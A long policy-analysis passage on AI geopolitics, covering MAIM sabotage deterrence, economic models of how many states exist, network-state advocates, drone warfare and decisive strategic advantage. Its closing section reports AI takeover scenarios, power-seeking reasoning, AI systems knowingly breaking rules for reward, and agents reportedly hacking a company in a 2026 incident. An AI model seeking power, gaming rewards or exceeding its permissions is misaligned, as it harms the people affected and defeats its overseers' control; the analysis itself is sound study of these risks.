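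MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in what each side has to observe. Governments can count missile silos from space, but a saboteur has to judge how close a research project is to a result that nobody has yet achieved. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold warns that rivals can see too little of each other's work and that a sudden advance could catch them off guard. Hendrycks, who edits AI Frontiers, and Khoja replied there that any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM. That is true, but under MAIM governments would have to act on observations that may be wrong.

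Attribution may matter less than it does under MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the fear of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody can prove who carried out the last attack. But they also want states to use early, mild attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. An anonymous attack doesn't work very well as a warning, because the rival's engineers might take it for a bug or its government might blame the wrong country.

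### How reliable must the sabotage be?

David Abecassis, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025), doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a determined builder. The institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has himself supported using force against AI projects, calling in 2023 for an international halt to advanced AI, with air strikes on rogue data centres if necessary. Abecassis points out that developers watch their training runs closely and can restore a version saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the machines it could have hit. In war games he has seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other constantly, and both kept building at a slower pace. He admits that this is a small sample, and invented scenarios are weak evidence about real governments.

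A little arithmetic shows why slowing down may not be enough. Suppose that superintelligence would be worth G to the state that built it, that the project costs C, and that sabotage has a probability q of stopping it for good. The state has no reason to begin if

C > (1 − q) × G

If G is 1,000 and C is 50, sabotage must work more than 95 per cent of the time, which no cyber unit could promise. The required success rate is lower if the builder doubts that it can stay in control of the AI. If it puts its chance of doing so at only one in ten, the expected gain falls to 100 and sabotage needs to work just over half the time, even before the builder counts the harm that an uncontrolled AI might cause. So MAIM works better against governments that are already worried about AI than against those that think they can handle it.

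Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, raised a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or a rival sabotages it, so in the formula it avoids only C by not trying. To increase the penalty for trying, the saboteur would have to threaten something beyond the project. Abecassis thinks MAIM would have to shift from denial towards punishment in this way, which makes uncontrolled escalation more likely.

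Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state that raced regardless. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and would have a reason to choose safer methods over a recursion. If it kept going after several warnings, everyone would know its intentions. They don't believe any state would persist at all costs against such a response.

Delay alone may also have some value. If sabotage held the Americans up for half a year, it would remove much of the lead that Ferguson thought they had over China, and much of the danger of domination. It would not prevent superintelligence, and might only mean that both countries reach it at about the same time.

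### Delaney's three claims

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney breaks the prediction that MAIM will happen into three claims and estimates the probability of each. He treats the United States as the builder and China as the saboteur, but notes that other pairs of rivals could fill these roles.

Delaney gives his highest probability, about 70 per cent, to the claim that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. A small lead could grow quickly once AI automates research, and Chinese intelligence will be watching. But even an early superintelligence might struggle to neutralise China's nuclear weapons, because their control systems can be cut off from outside networks. Delaney thinks an attempt to disable the whole arsenal could leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation. Influential people in China also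 seem more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence.

If China does expect to lose its power, Delaney gives a 60 per cent chance that it will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months. Governments care about few things more than their own sovereignty, and the United States cannot easily commit itself to future restraint. It could write into the specifications of its AI models that they must not help to overthrow foreign governments, but Delaney doubts that it would restrict itself so tightly. China might still hold back because it feared American retaliation or expected to copy American advances in time.

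He again estimates a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Most Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and China might offer to limit its own projects in return. But American leaders could take the threats for a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, or decide that giving in would look weak.

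Multiplying 0.7 by 0.6 and 0.6 gives about 25 per cent. The three probabilities are one analyst's judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. If each were 80 per cent, it would be 51 per cent. Delaney's definition also leaves out the best case for deterrence, in which the United States holds back because it expects attacks and China never needs to make any. The claim about a six-month delay through attacks would then be false, even though MAIM had worked perfectly. His 25 per cent is therefore a better estimate of the chance that sabotage will work than of the chance that fear of sabotage will deter.

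Delaney treats all this as separate from whether MAIM is desirable. Someone who thinks a rushed superintelligence would almost certainly escape control might accept a few missile strikes to prevent it, while someone who thinks the strikes could cause a nuclear winter would rather risk the race.

### Would anyone know where the line was?

Abecassis compares MAIM with seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line, the act that triggers a response. The threatening state's rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, the threatening state must be able to see it cross, and both must know where the line is. The other four are that the threatening state has the means to respond, that it has the will to respond, that the threatened harm outweighs the rival's gain from crossing, and that the rival weighs harm against gain when it decides.

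Hendrycks has proposed setting the red line at a recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do fully automated AI research. Abecassis objects that this comes too late to leave much time to respond, and that a country can get there gradually. A model that writes better software also does better AI research, so each step looks like ordinary progress. He also finds the plan for inspections circular. A state needs inspections to know whether a rival has crossed the line, but it can demand them only by threatening to respond to a violation it cannot yet see.

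Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, and that vague red lines can also deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies. This comparison makes MAIM look stronger than it is, because a state would gain little from blacking out American cities in peacetime but might gain enormously from superintelligence.

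Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, draws the opposite lesson from cyber conflict. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), she observes that the great powers have struggled to discourage each other from developing and using malicious software in general, but have had more success in deterring specific attacks. She expects the same of AI. A government can say which uses of a military AI system it would punish, but it would struggle to describe a system that nobody has built, or to name reliable signs that a rival is about to build it. If everyone agrees that such a system would bring an enormous advantage, no threat may be large enough to stop them from building it.

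She also points out that the builders are mostly private companies. A threat against the United States may not influence a company that stands to profit while the public bears most of the risk of war. Delaney expects the US government to take more control once attacks begin. That is plausible, but by then the threat has already failed to prevent a confrontation. Lonergan concedes that a rival could threaten power supplies, data centres and access to chips. She mainly doubts that governments would know when to threaten them.

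### A threat that works only on believers

MAIM can work only if the important governments already believe in it. Leonard Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that a government will slow down only if it thinks its rivals are prepared to attack, and that it will think so mainly if it believes they regard advanced AI as a route to domination or disaster. A government that doesn't expect an attack may go ahead with a project that it considers harmless but its rivals find intolerable.

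Hendrycks and Khoja think the message will get through. Spy agencies and cyber commands routinely watch rival technology and prepare attacks on it, and strategic ideas can change quickly. MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But even when a cyber command has prepared an attack, the president may be far from willing to order a missile strike.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect MAIM to become less effective over time. It depends on large data centres that a rival can find and hit. Better chips and algorithms let developers do more with less hardware, and better distributed training lets them spread the work over many sites. Sabotage could delay the most advanced projects, but it could not stop these improvements. Hendrycks and Khoja largely agree, since they hope only that MAIM will give states some years to move to a regime based on verification. MAIM alone would therefore not produce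 permanent lock-in.

MAIM's last years might be the most dangerous. If AI companies learned to stop cyberattacks and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left. A government might then bomb the wrong data centre because its rival had started to hide the real one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that states in such a standoff would train their AI systems to prevail over foreign enemies, which might encourage the systems to seek power. They weigh this against the extra time MAIM would allow for making AI safe, and the risk of nuclear war that an unrestrained race would also bring. They cannot say whether MAIM or a race is more dangerous.

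Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would rather change the incentives to race, which they set out as a simple game. In the usual version, a state gets a payoff of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint against a racer, so each state does better by racing whatever the other does. They think that the dangers of a race and the doubtful prospect of domination reduce the payoff of racing alone to 3 and of mutual racing to 1. A state that expects restraint from its rival then gains nothing by racing, though one that expects a race still prefers to join it. Even moderately effective sabotage would push the payoff of racing alone below 3, so each side would do better to hold back if it expected the other to. On these numbers, MAIM does not need to be nearly 95 per cent reliable, because it only has to protect mutual restraint, which both sides already prefer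 to mutual racing.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) also uses game theory to argue that self-interest can favour a moratorium on superintelligence, depending on the states' capacities, the size of the winner's advantage and the level of uncertainty. It lists the lack of ways to verify an agreement as a practical obstacle. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same point to defend MAIM, arguing that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a halt that nobody could enforce. Abecassis would enforce a halt earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or the sites that house large numbers of them. These are easier to monitor than a model's abilities, but intervening there would delay some of AI's benefits. The debate was still unresolved in October 2026, when *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) referred readers to Abecassis and to Hendrycks and colleagues for different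 views.

### Who keeps the chips and the models

A threat to destroy data centres cannot restrain a terrorist group that has none. The strategy of Hendrycks and colleagues therefore includes non-proliferation, alongside deterrence and measures to keep a country competitive. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track fissile material, by recording every owner, carrying out inspections and acting against smugglers. Companies would guard their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. They would also build safeguards against misuse into the models.

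Hendrycks and colleagues present these controls as a way to restrict terrorists and rogue states, not ordinary countries. But the controls would favour countries that already have chips and models, because those countries would decide who counted as a legitimate buyer. A small state that wanted its own advanced AI would need their permission. A breakaway province would be in a worse position, since the government it was trying to leave would probably call it a rogue actor.

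The recommended level of security would divide countries in the same way. Hendrycks thinks protecting models from terrorists and disloyal employees is more important than protecting them from superpowers, which is far harder. Delaney goes further and suggests that supporters of MAIM should not aim for the highest of the five commonly used security levels, so that rival powers can see into each other's projects and disrupt them. Chinese spies could then get access to American models, but most other countries could not. China would keep some assurance about American intentions, while countries without first-rate spies would have to trust both the United States and China.

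Such a country could not take part in the deterrence either, because threatening a superpower's data centres takes a good intelligence service, a capable cyber force or long-range missiles. Smaller states might still benefit if the great powers prevented each other from dominating the world, but they would be relying on a balance they could not maintain.

This strategy could even leave Taiwan less secure. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call American reliance on Taiwanese chips "a glaring vulnerability" and urge the United States to make more of its own. That is sensible advice for the United States, but its reliance on those chips is one reason it might defend Taiwan.

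### Widening the circle

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, is meant to give more countries a say. It would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources and move most of the chips used for advanced AI to a few sites under its supervision. This body would be modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of recent enemies under a common authority after the Second World War. It would develop AI cautiously and share the results. Members would later regain more of the computing power for approved uses, under quotas based on population and need rather than on who was ahead at the start.

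If a member broke the rules, the organisation could cut off its access to the best models and eventually to computing power. States would also share a switch to turn off a dangerous project, and a minority of perhaps 30 per cent could use it. With 100 members and equal votes, 30 small countries could stop a project that the United States and China both wanted. In an extreme case, a state with the means could still attack a site by itself, even one run by the organisation, so the organisation's sites would also be far from cities.

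This answers part of the complaint about entrenchment. It also deals with a gap in MAIM. Two countries with equally good AI can still compete over how ruthlessly they use it, and one might gain the upper hand by automating its factories and army faster, without breaking any rule about research. Under the new strategy, the organisation would monitor how members used their AI as well as how they built it.

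The hard part is getting the United States and China to join. They would have to hand over their greatest advantage to a body in which much weaker countries could outvote them. The strategy relies on France, Britain and the European Union to start a coalition and announce in advance what kinds of AI development they might act against. France and Britain have nuclear weapons, but most of the other countries that would gain a vote have no comparable threat. The collective switch would work only once the chips were under common control, so until then the countries able to apply pressure would mostly be those that can do so today.

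## The case that cheap deterrence would produce many small sovereign states

MAIM would leave small countries depending on threats that only great powers can make. The argument for fragmentation assumes instead that a small country, or even a province, could afford its own deterrent.

People put up with living in large, varied countries partly because large countries are better able to defend themselves. A region with its own language might want its own schools, courts and taxes, but a stronger neighbour could bully or invade it if it left, so it stays. If a few million people could make any attack on them ruinous for the attacker, they would no longer need a big country for protection, and they would have less to fear from the government they were leaving.

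Many regions might want such a deterrent. Ted Gurr's *Minorities at Risk* data, which Spolaore (2012) cites in *The Economics of Political Borders*, show secessionist movements in at least 52 countries. How much a deterrent would help them depends on how much the need for defence holds large countries together.

### A model of how large countries get

The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore set out the best-known model of this trade-off in *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997). In the model, the world's population is spread evenly along a line, and the population and the length of the line both equal 1. Each country is a stretch of the line with its government in the middle. A person's position represents both where he lives and what he wants, so someone far from the capital also gets laws and policies that suit him less well. A government costs the same however many people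 it serves, so a large country can share the cost among more taxpayers.

Let s be the size of a country, h the cost of diversity (what a person loses for each unit of distance from the government) and k the fixed cost of a government. People live anywhere from 0 to s/2 away from their capital, so the average distance is s/4. Each of them pays k/s in tax. The average cost per person is therefore

hs/4 + k/s

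A larger country makes the first part bigger and the second part smaller. The total is lowest where the two effects cancel out, at h/4 = k/s². The best size is then s = 2√(k/h), and since the line has length 1, the best number of countries is

N = ½√(h/k)

With h = 1 and k = 0.0001, this gives 50 countries. Each person loses 0.005 through distance and pays 0.005 in tax. The best number would be 100 if a government cost a quarter as much and 25 if it cost four times as much.

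Defence is part of k, the fixed cost of being a country. If armed forces made up three-quarters of that cost and a new weapon did their job for almost nothing, the best number of countries would double. If they made up only a tenth, it would rise from 50 to about 53. Because the number depends on the square root of k, a new deterrent would raise it much only if it were far cheaper than the armed forces it replaced and those forces had been a large part of k. A deterrent that cost more than today's armies would push towards fewer countries.

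Nobody has measured h or k in these units, so the model can't predict how many countries there will be. It is useful for working out whether a change would raise or lower that number.

### Why voters would create too many

A planner trying to keep the total burden of taxes and distance from a capital down would choose 50 countries, but voters would choose more. Suppose somebody proposes a 51st country, with all the borders shifting to make room. Everyone's tax would go up by 0.0001. The average person's benefit from being closer to a capital would be worth slightly less than that, so the change isn't worth making overall. But the median voter would get almost twice the average benefit, which is more than the tax increase, and so would vote for it.

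To see why, suppose one country that covers the whole line splits in two. The half of the population living nearest the ends get a quarter of the line closer to their capital. The rest gain less or lose, and people who lived beside the old capital end up a quarter of the line from a new one. The average gain is only an eighth of the line. The losses fall heavily on a minority in the middle, whom the majority can outvote. Voters keep adding countries this way until there are √(h/2k), or about 71 in the example.

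That agrees with the 1997 paper's conclusion that there will be inefficiently many countries unless governments pay outlying regions to stay. Such payments could leave everyone better off than a split would, but Spolaore explains why they are rare. A government can't easily observe how much a region dislikes being ruled from the capital, and some of the discontented regions are rich, so poorer taxpayers would have to subsidise them. The region also has to trust that the government won't cut the payments once the region has given up the option of leaving. Italy dealt with this problem in South Tyrol, its mostly German-speaking province, through a 1971 treaty with Austria that allowed disputes to go to the International Court of Justice.

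A regional deterrent could work like that treaty. A province that could safely leave at any time would have less reason to leave now, because the central government would have a strong reason to keep its promises. Cheap deterrence might therefore produce both more states and more autonomous provinces within existing ones.

Another assumption of the model is that nobody can be forced to belong to a country, but real governments often use force to keep provinces. Spolaore describes rulers who live off their subjects' taxes, care little for what those subjects want, and build countries that are too big. A province with a weapon that could hold off the capital's army could no longer be kept by force, which would make the world more like the model. In dictatorships, this could matter more than any saving on the defence budget.

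But the province would have to get the weapon while the capital still ran its police, its customs posts and perhaps its power stations. A government that expected the province to be able to deter it in two years would have good reason to act before then. The argument is strongest for regions that already have their own armed forces, or that could secretly build a deterrent from ordinary commercial equipment.

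### What the threat of war changes

In the simple model, defence is just one more item in the cost of government. Alesina and Spolaore (2000), in *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations*, make it depend on how dangerous the world is. People meet in random pairs, and each pair has something worth 2e to divide. Two people from the same country always share it equally. Two people from different countries do the same if they are at peace, but with probability w there is a conflict, and then each gets a share in proportion to what his country spends on defence. (The paper writes p for this probability, which here already stands for the chance of retaliation.)

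Every country has a reason to arm. If all countries are the same size, they spend the same amount and their weapons cancel out, so each person ends up with the peacetime amount, e, minus the cost of the weapons. That cost is (1 − s)we/2 per person, which is lower in large countries because more of the people their citizens meet are fellow citizens. It is 0.25we per person in a world of two countries and 0.45we, or 80 per cent more, in a world of ten.

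Danger therefore makes people want bigger countries. Each additional country raises everybody's defence bill, which cancels out part of what the median voter gains by being closer to a capital. The number of countries that voters choose becomes

N = √((h − we)/2k)

With no danger, this gives 71 countries, as before. If *we* is 0.75, it gives 35. Going from a dangerous world to a safe one about doubles the number of countries, even though the cost of running a government hasn't changed.

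This is the clearest reason to think that successful deterrence would break states up. If fear of hyperwar stopped countries from attacking each other, w would drop, and people would have one less reason to stay in a large country. Peace would keep foreign armies from changing borders, which is the basis of the argument for preservation, but Alesina and Spolaore argue that it also weakens the union inside those borders.

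If people feared hyperwar but deterrence did not reliably prevent it, the threat would therefore hold states together. Spolaore quotes Machiavelli's remark that idleness and peace usually cause republics to fall apart, while fear and war unite them. The prediction of fragmentation depends on deterrence working well enough that ordinary people stop worrying about invasion.

The model probably overestimates how far w would fall. Alesina and Spolaore use "conflict" to mean much more than war, including threats and a strong country's influence in trade talks. A small country with a devastating weapon could deter an invasion, but it could hardly threaten mutual destruction over fishing quotas, so larger countries would still have an advantage in such disputes.

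A world of many small countries might not be peaceful either. If each country has a share s of the world's population, and a share w of meetings between foreigners end in conflict, then the share of all meetings that end in conflict is w(1 − s). With two equal countries and w at 40 per cent, that share is 20 per cent. If w falls to 30 per cent and the two countries break up into eight equal ones, the share rises to 26 per cent, because far more meetings are now between foreigners. Alesina and Spolaore find that this can happen when the world starts out with a few large countries, and they suggest it as a reason why local wars did not become rarer after the Cold War. In *War, Peace, and the Size of Countries* (2005), they also show how clearer international "property rights" may lead countries to break up and local conflicts to multiply. Deterrence could have a similar effect, because it is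 a kind of property right that each country enforces for itself.

The argument so far assumes that majorities redraw borders by agreement. An earlier version of the conflict paper, *International Conflict, Defense Spending and the Size of Countries* (1996), also considers regions that secede unilaterally. Its simulations confirm that large countries are more likely to lose regions when there is less danger. But with one set of numbers, voters redrawing the map by agreement would settle on about 27 countries, while no region would gain by seceding even if there were as few as six. A small group that secedes has to pay for a whole government by itself and spend more per person on defence. Countries several times larger than their people want can therefore hold together, and it might take a large fall in danger to break them up.

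Alesina and Spolaore leave out alliances, which let small countries shelter behind large ones, and they acknowledge that voting on borders is far from realistic where there is international conflict. They also leave out ethnic minorities that live among other people, since their model places people on a line where everyone resembles their neighbours. Defence in the model is a contest in which the country that spends more gets the bigger share. The model includes no weapon that lets a small country ruin a large one, so applying it to cheap deterrence is an inference that they don't make.

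### Rich small states and machine armies

Allen and Husain, who gave "hyperwar" its current meaning, address some of what the economists leave out. In a 2018 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, they argue that the size of armies has largely decided conventional wars, and that skill, terrain and technology have given the smaller side only limited help. Autonomous weapons would change this, because a country could fight without many soldiers. Its strength would depend instead on whether it could attract talented people, acquire technology developed elsewhere and pay for the factories.

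Allen and Husain give Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as examples. Both have small populations and already greatly influence their region through money and technology. Allen and Husain think hyperwar will multiply this influence many times over. They imagine ships the size of helicopter carriers, with hardly anyone aboard, carrying autonomous aircraft to distant parts of the world, while robotic factories make simple machines that run on very sophisticated software.

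A country of 5 million people who each earn $60,000 has the same total income as a country of 100 million who each earn $3,000. The larger country is 20 times stronger if strength depends on the number of soldiers, but the two are equally strong if it depends on what each country can buy.

A province that wants to secede usually has to deter its own country's government. If a rich province earns a fifth of the national income, the government still has the other four-fifths. Replacing soldiers with machines makes the province's smaller population matter less, but this doesn't help it much because the government can buy four times as many of the same machines. The province would be safe only if its machines could punish the rest of the country without first defeating its forces. Waltz, drawing on Brodie, uses this distinction to separate missiles from battleships, which have to fight other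 battleships.

Allen and Husain don't discuss secession, and they set nuclear weapons aside as a special case that lets small states such as Israel and North Korea hold off their enemies. The small states they have in mind want to act like great powers. Their aircraft would fly into enemy airspace to punish rivals, which could deter an attack but could just as easily start a war. Allen and Husain also worry that leaders will find war easier to justify when they lose only machines. If so, w would rise, which favours large countries in the economists' model.

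Large countries with big, ageing forces could also modernise them cheaply by adding sensors and software. China has already been turning fighter jets from the 1950s and 1960s into drones. Still, if Allen and Husain are right, a rich country of 5 million people could buy a kind of force that it would never have had enough people to man. This makes the fragmentation argument more plausible, but only for wealthy regions.

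### The advocates of small sovereignty

Economists ask how many countries there would be. Several writers popular in the technology industry argue that there should be far more, but they say little about how the new ones would defend themselves.

*The Sovereign Individual*, written by James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg in the 1990s, comes closest to an argument about weapons. Its thesis, as Zimmerman (2024) presents it in *Yes, we still need the military*, is that technology determines how large a political unit must be to protect people. Gunpowder and industry favoured big states, but microchips favour small groups because a cheap guided weapon such as the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, can destroy a very expensive aircraft. Aggression then becomes less rewarding, so there is less of it.

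Davidson and Rees-Mogg also argue that rich people will move to wherever taxes are low, because they can work from anywhere and keep their savings in digital currency that no government can seize. They expect that governments that can't tax won't be able to pay for large wars, and that private contractors will sell protection instead. Both men were advisers on offshore wealth, and their book includes instructions for moving money to Bermuda through them.

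Balaji Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, proposes a "network state", an online community with strong shared values that would raise money together, buy pieces of land around the world and eventually win diplomatic recognition. He too relies on encryption, arguing that an army can't seize property without the key to it. He suggests making the capital virtual because nobody could invade it. He allows that, for physical safety, a network state could "contract with an existing sovereign for defense".

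Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who wrote under the name Mencius Moldbug, proposes the largest number of states. In his Patchwork, tens of thousands of tiny countries replace today's governments. A company with shareholders runs each one, and residents have no vote but may leave. To protect the owners against a coup, Yarvin wants cryptographic locks on every weapon, so that soldiers can't fire without codes that the shareholders ultimately control. To prevent wars between countries, he relies heavily on the profit motive, since a business doesn't seek glory and wars are expensive. But the same motive would lead a business to take over a neighbour if p × D were less than G. Patchwork therefore needs each tiny country to have a frightening deterrent, or allies that have one.

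The British philosopher Nick Land admires Patchwork and treats it as the core of neoreaction, the anti-democratic movement that grew up around Yarvin's blog. Bauer and Tomažin (2017) interviewed him for *The Only Thing I Would Impose is Fragmentation*, where he said that his one strategic aim was to break up the English-speaking world. Land values fragmentation because it lets people find out what works. He argues that science and markets make progress because nobody decides the result in advance, and because bad theories and companies fail. He would like political experiments to be small enough that people can learn from the failures without everyone being ruined.

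Land also said that fragmentation could only protect him, and that he didn't feel protected by large English-speaking states. He was living in Shanghai at the time, and declined to recommend fragmentation to the Chinese or the Russians. If the English-speaking countries split up while China and Russia stayed whole, the resulting states would face two large nuclear powers, and Land doesn't explain what would hold them back.

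### Who would protect them?

Madeline Zimmerman, who works on defence at the software company Palantir, likes the idea of new kinds of community but denies that they could be sovereign without a powerful army or a protector who has one. A network state would probably have to lease its land from another state, because governments rarely sell territory, and would then depend on that state's soldiers. Settling at sea may not avoid the claims of existing states either. Thailand accused a couple who lived in a floating house about 12 miles off its coast of violating its sovereignty, and sent its navy.

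Zimmerman is also unconvinced that governments will run out of money. Most people pay taxes because they don't want to go to prison, and companies report salaries because they want to do business legally. When the cryptocurrency exchange Binance broke American rules, the government fined it $4.3 billion and its chief executive stepped down. Coinbase, Srinivasan's old company, has chosen to cooperate with regulators. Moving to a country with lower taxes helps only if that country can defend itself. She quotes the economics writer Noah Smith, who warned that if the United States collapsed, people who had fled to Singapore or Estonia might soon be under Chinese or Russian rule.

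Zimmerman's main military point is that large states can buy cheap weapons too. A government could order 100,000 Stingers. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, told an interviewer that with large numbers of autonomous systems, industrial capacity matters more than who is defending, and that China would have a huge advantage over a much smaller country. Zimmerman adds that she has never seen anyone argue that Taiwan could defend itself alone, and that Ukraine depends heavily on foreign aid despite its clever use of drones. Her employer and Anduril both sell to the American military and have an interest in big orders, but her point about Taiwan holds regardless.

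Zimmerman's arguments seriously weaken the case for relying on encryption or hired guards. An army that has occupied a town can threaten the residents instead of cracking their passwords. The arguments are less effective against a true deterrent, which can work without matching the attacker's industrial capacity. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, yet the United States has been careful not to attack it since it got the bomb. The dispute therefore depends on whether hyperwar will ever give a small country a comparable deterrent at a price a province could afford.

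Needing a protector doesn't rule out fragmentation either. Srinivasan points out that most recognised countries already leave much of their defence to someone else. An independent region might replace its old capital's protection with that of a distant ally. Estonia, for example, was once part of the Soviet Union and is now in NATO. But allies can choose whom to protect, so the number of new states would depend on how many the great powers were willing to defend. A great power might welcome the breakup of a rival but oppose the breakup of an ally. Tens of thousands of small states would need either a deterrent each or a single guardian willing to protect them all.

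Zimmerman himself hopes that one or a few states will be so clearly able to win a war that nobody starts one. Small communities could flourish under that arrangement, but only if the dominant state or states allowed it.

### Seceding and falling apart

*Patchwork, A Reader*, an anthology from Cave Complex, reprints Yarvin, Land and other writers who want new societies. Its first item, though, is Robert Kaplan's "The Coming Anarchy", a journalist's account of West Africa in the early 1990s. Kaplan found that Sierra Leone's government controlled only the capital and part of the countryside, and only by day. Rebels and two armies from the war in neighbouring Liberia held much of the rest, a division that nobody had voted for or designed.

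A country can fragment through secession or collapse. A region secedes when its people or leaders decide to form a state, and if they succeed, there is one more government that can sign treaties, collect taxes and keep its promises. A state collapses when its government can no longer enforce its orders, and usually no new state takes its place. Alesina and Spolaore's model covers only secession. In it, people within a country never fight each other and every region always has a working government.

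Deterrence also works differently against a new state than against an armed band. A new state has a capital, a border and a population, so its old government knows whom it is dealing with and each can threaten the other. An armed band with a container full of drones may have none of these, so the government may not know who attacked it or have anything to hit in return. Allen and Husain cite an attack by unknown parties who sent 13 drones against a Russian air base in Syria. The Russians stopped the drones with anti-aircraft fire and jamming, but Allen and Husain wonder what a larger attack with better software would have done. They expect insurgents to build such forces with 3D printers, mobile phones and free flight-control software, and to destabilise countries that can't afford good defences.

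The New Atlantis' *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* (2026) develops this into a forecast for the whole world. The essay starts from two operations in June 2025. On 1 June, Ukraine attacked bombers deep inside Russia with drones hidden in lorries. It had trained software to recognise the aircraft and their weakest points from photographs of one in a museum. On 13 June, Israel used small drones launched from inside Iran to knock out radars and missile sites just before its air force arrived. For centuries, a large country could assume that whatever lay far from its borders was fairly safe, but both of these attacks were launched from inside the target country.

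The New Atlantis essay predicts that rebels and terrorists will learn the same methods. Where the state is weak, as in parts of Yemen and Pakistan, small groups could repeatedly attack power stations and water works from far away until people stopped relying on the government for protection. The state would still exist in name, but warlords or companies would provide whatever order there was. The essay's model for these companies is the Hudson's Bay Company, which held a British charter and raised militias, enforced laws and made agreements with indigenous peoples across much of North America.

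Neither of the June operations shows that a small group could do this. Israel and Ukraine are states whose skilled intelligence services spent a long time smuggling the drones into place, and Israel followed up with its air force. The New Atlantis concedes that the Ukrainian raid didn't change the war at the front, and it calls its own forecast a thought experiment that may not come true. Kaplan's earlier forecasts are another reason for caution. In the 1990s he told readers not to count on the Ivory Coast existing in 2025, and he thought Nigeria was likely to split into several pieces. Both countries have since gone through terrible violence, but their borders are the same. Outsiders kept recognising their governments even when they had lost much of their territory.

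The New Atlantis predicts that states in Europe, North America, Russia and parts of East Asia will consolidate rather than fragment, because their governments have the money and institutions to adapt. They would track everyone inside their borders, search private messages for signs of discontent and use AI in their armed forces to police their own territory. The essay compares them to the Catholic Church, which lost half of Europe after the invention of printing and became more centralised and disciplined in what remained. Land uses the same invention to predict that the old authorities will crumble for good, so the history of printing is weak evidence for either prediction.

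Such states would be hard to leave. A secessionist movement has to hold meetings, raise money and persuade people before it has any weapons, and an attentive government could stop it at each stage. Allen and Husain ask whether anyone could organise dissent under constant AI surveillance. Spolaore adds that rulers can reduce the diversity of their subjects' wishes by repression or, more gently, through schools and propaganda. In the simple model, cutting h to a quarter lowers the best number of countries from 50 to 25, the same effect as making government four times as expensive. AI might also make government cheaper by doing the work of officials. That would raise the number again, since a small country could run the same software as a large one, but a region could benefit only after seceding.

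If The New Atlantis is right, the weapons would break up the places least able to build a working state after independence. The rich regions with the best chance of running one would stay under governments that watched them more closely than before.

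## The case that no balance lasts and one power prevails

The arguments for preservation and for fragmentation both depend on a state under attack being able to hit back. But if one state's AI got far enough ahead, that state might be able to disable everyone else's weapons, including nuclear missiles, and suffer little in return. Fear of retaliation would then protect only the leading state, and both the old deterrents of large countries and the cheap ones of small countries would lose most of their value.

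### What a decisive lead would have to achieve

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define a decisive strategic advantage more strictly than Hendrycks and his co-authors do. Under their definition, the leader must be able not only to disarm or dominate all rivals but also to keep its position indefinitely. America's monopoly on the atomic bomb would not qualify, because it ended after four years.

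Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks AI could provide such an advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his claim that it would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents" and his view that a lead of a few months might be enough. Suppose two countries make the same progress six months apart. If the abilities of the best AI double every year, the leader's AI is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If AI systems take over the research and abilities double every month, the same six-month lead makes the leader's AI 64 times as capable.

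The leader would still have to turn its software into a way of stopping nuclear retaliation. It might find and destroy submarines and mobile launchers, break into the systems that control them, or shoot down any missiles the rival managed to launch. If a rival has 300 warheads and the leader has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, three will get through on average, and the chance that none will is only about 5 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, the leader would need about a 99.965 per cent chance of stopping each one.

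This calculation assumes that each warhead's survival is independent of the others', which may be wrong. One flaw in the control software might disable the whole arsenal, or one wrong assumption about where the submarines are might let most of them survive. The leader might also accept some losses. In the inequality p × D > G, the gain G has so far been something like a province. Here it would be lasting control over the world, so the leader might take risks that no government would take for a province.

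### Three ways a race could end

AI Scenarios' *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) works out what would follow if such an advantage were possible and states had no agreement to stop dangerous development. It assumes that once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI will also improve it fastest and can turn that lead into military power. The United States and China would therefore race to superintelligence. One of them might win and dominate the world, or the one falling behind might attack before it was too late, starting a great-power war. The developers might also lose control of their AI, leaving humanity extinct or permanently powerless.

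An AI might take power from people even if it didn't hate them, since almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and nobody able to switch the AI off. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward, citing investigations of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. That incident fell far short of taking over a country.

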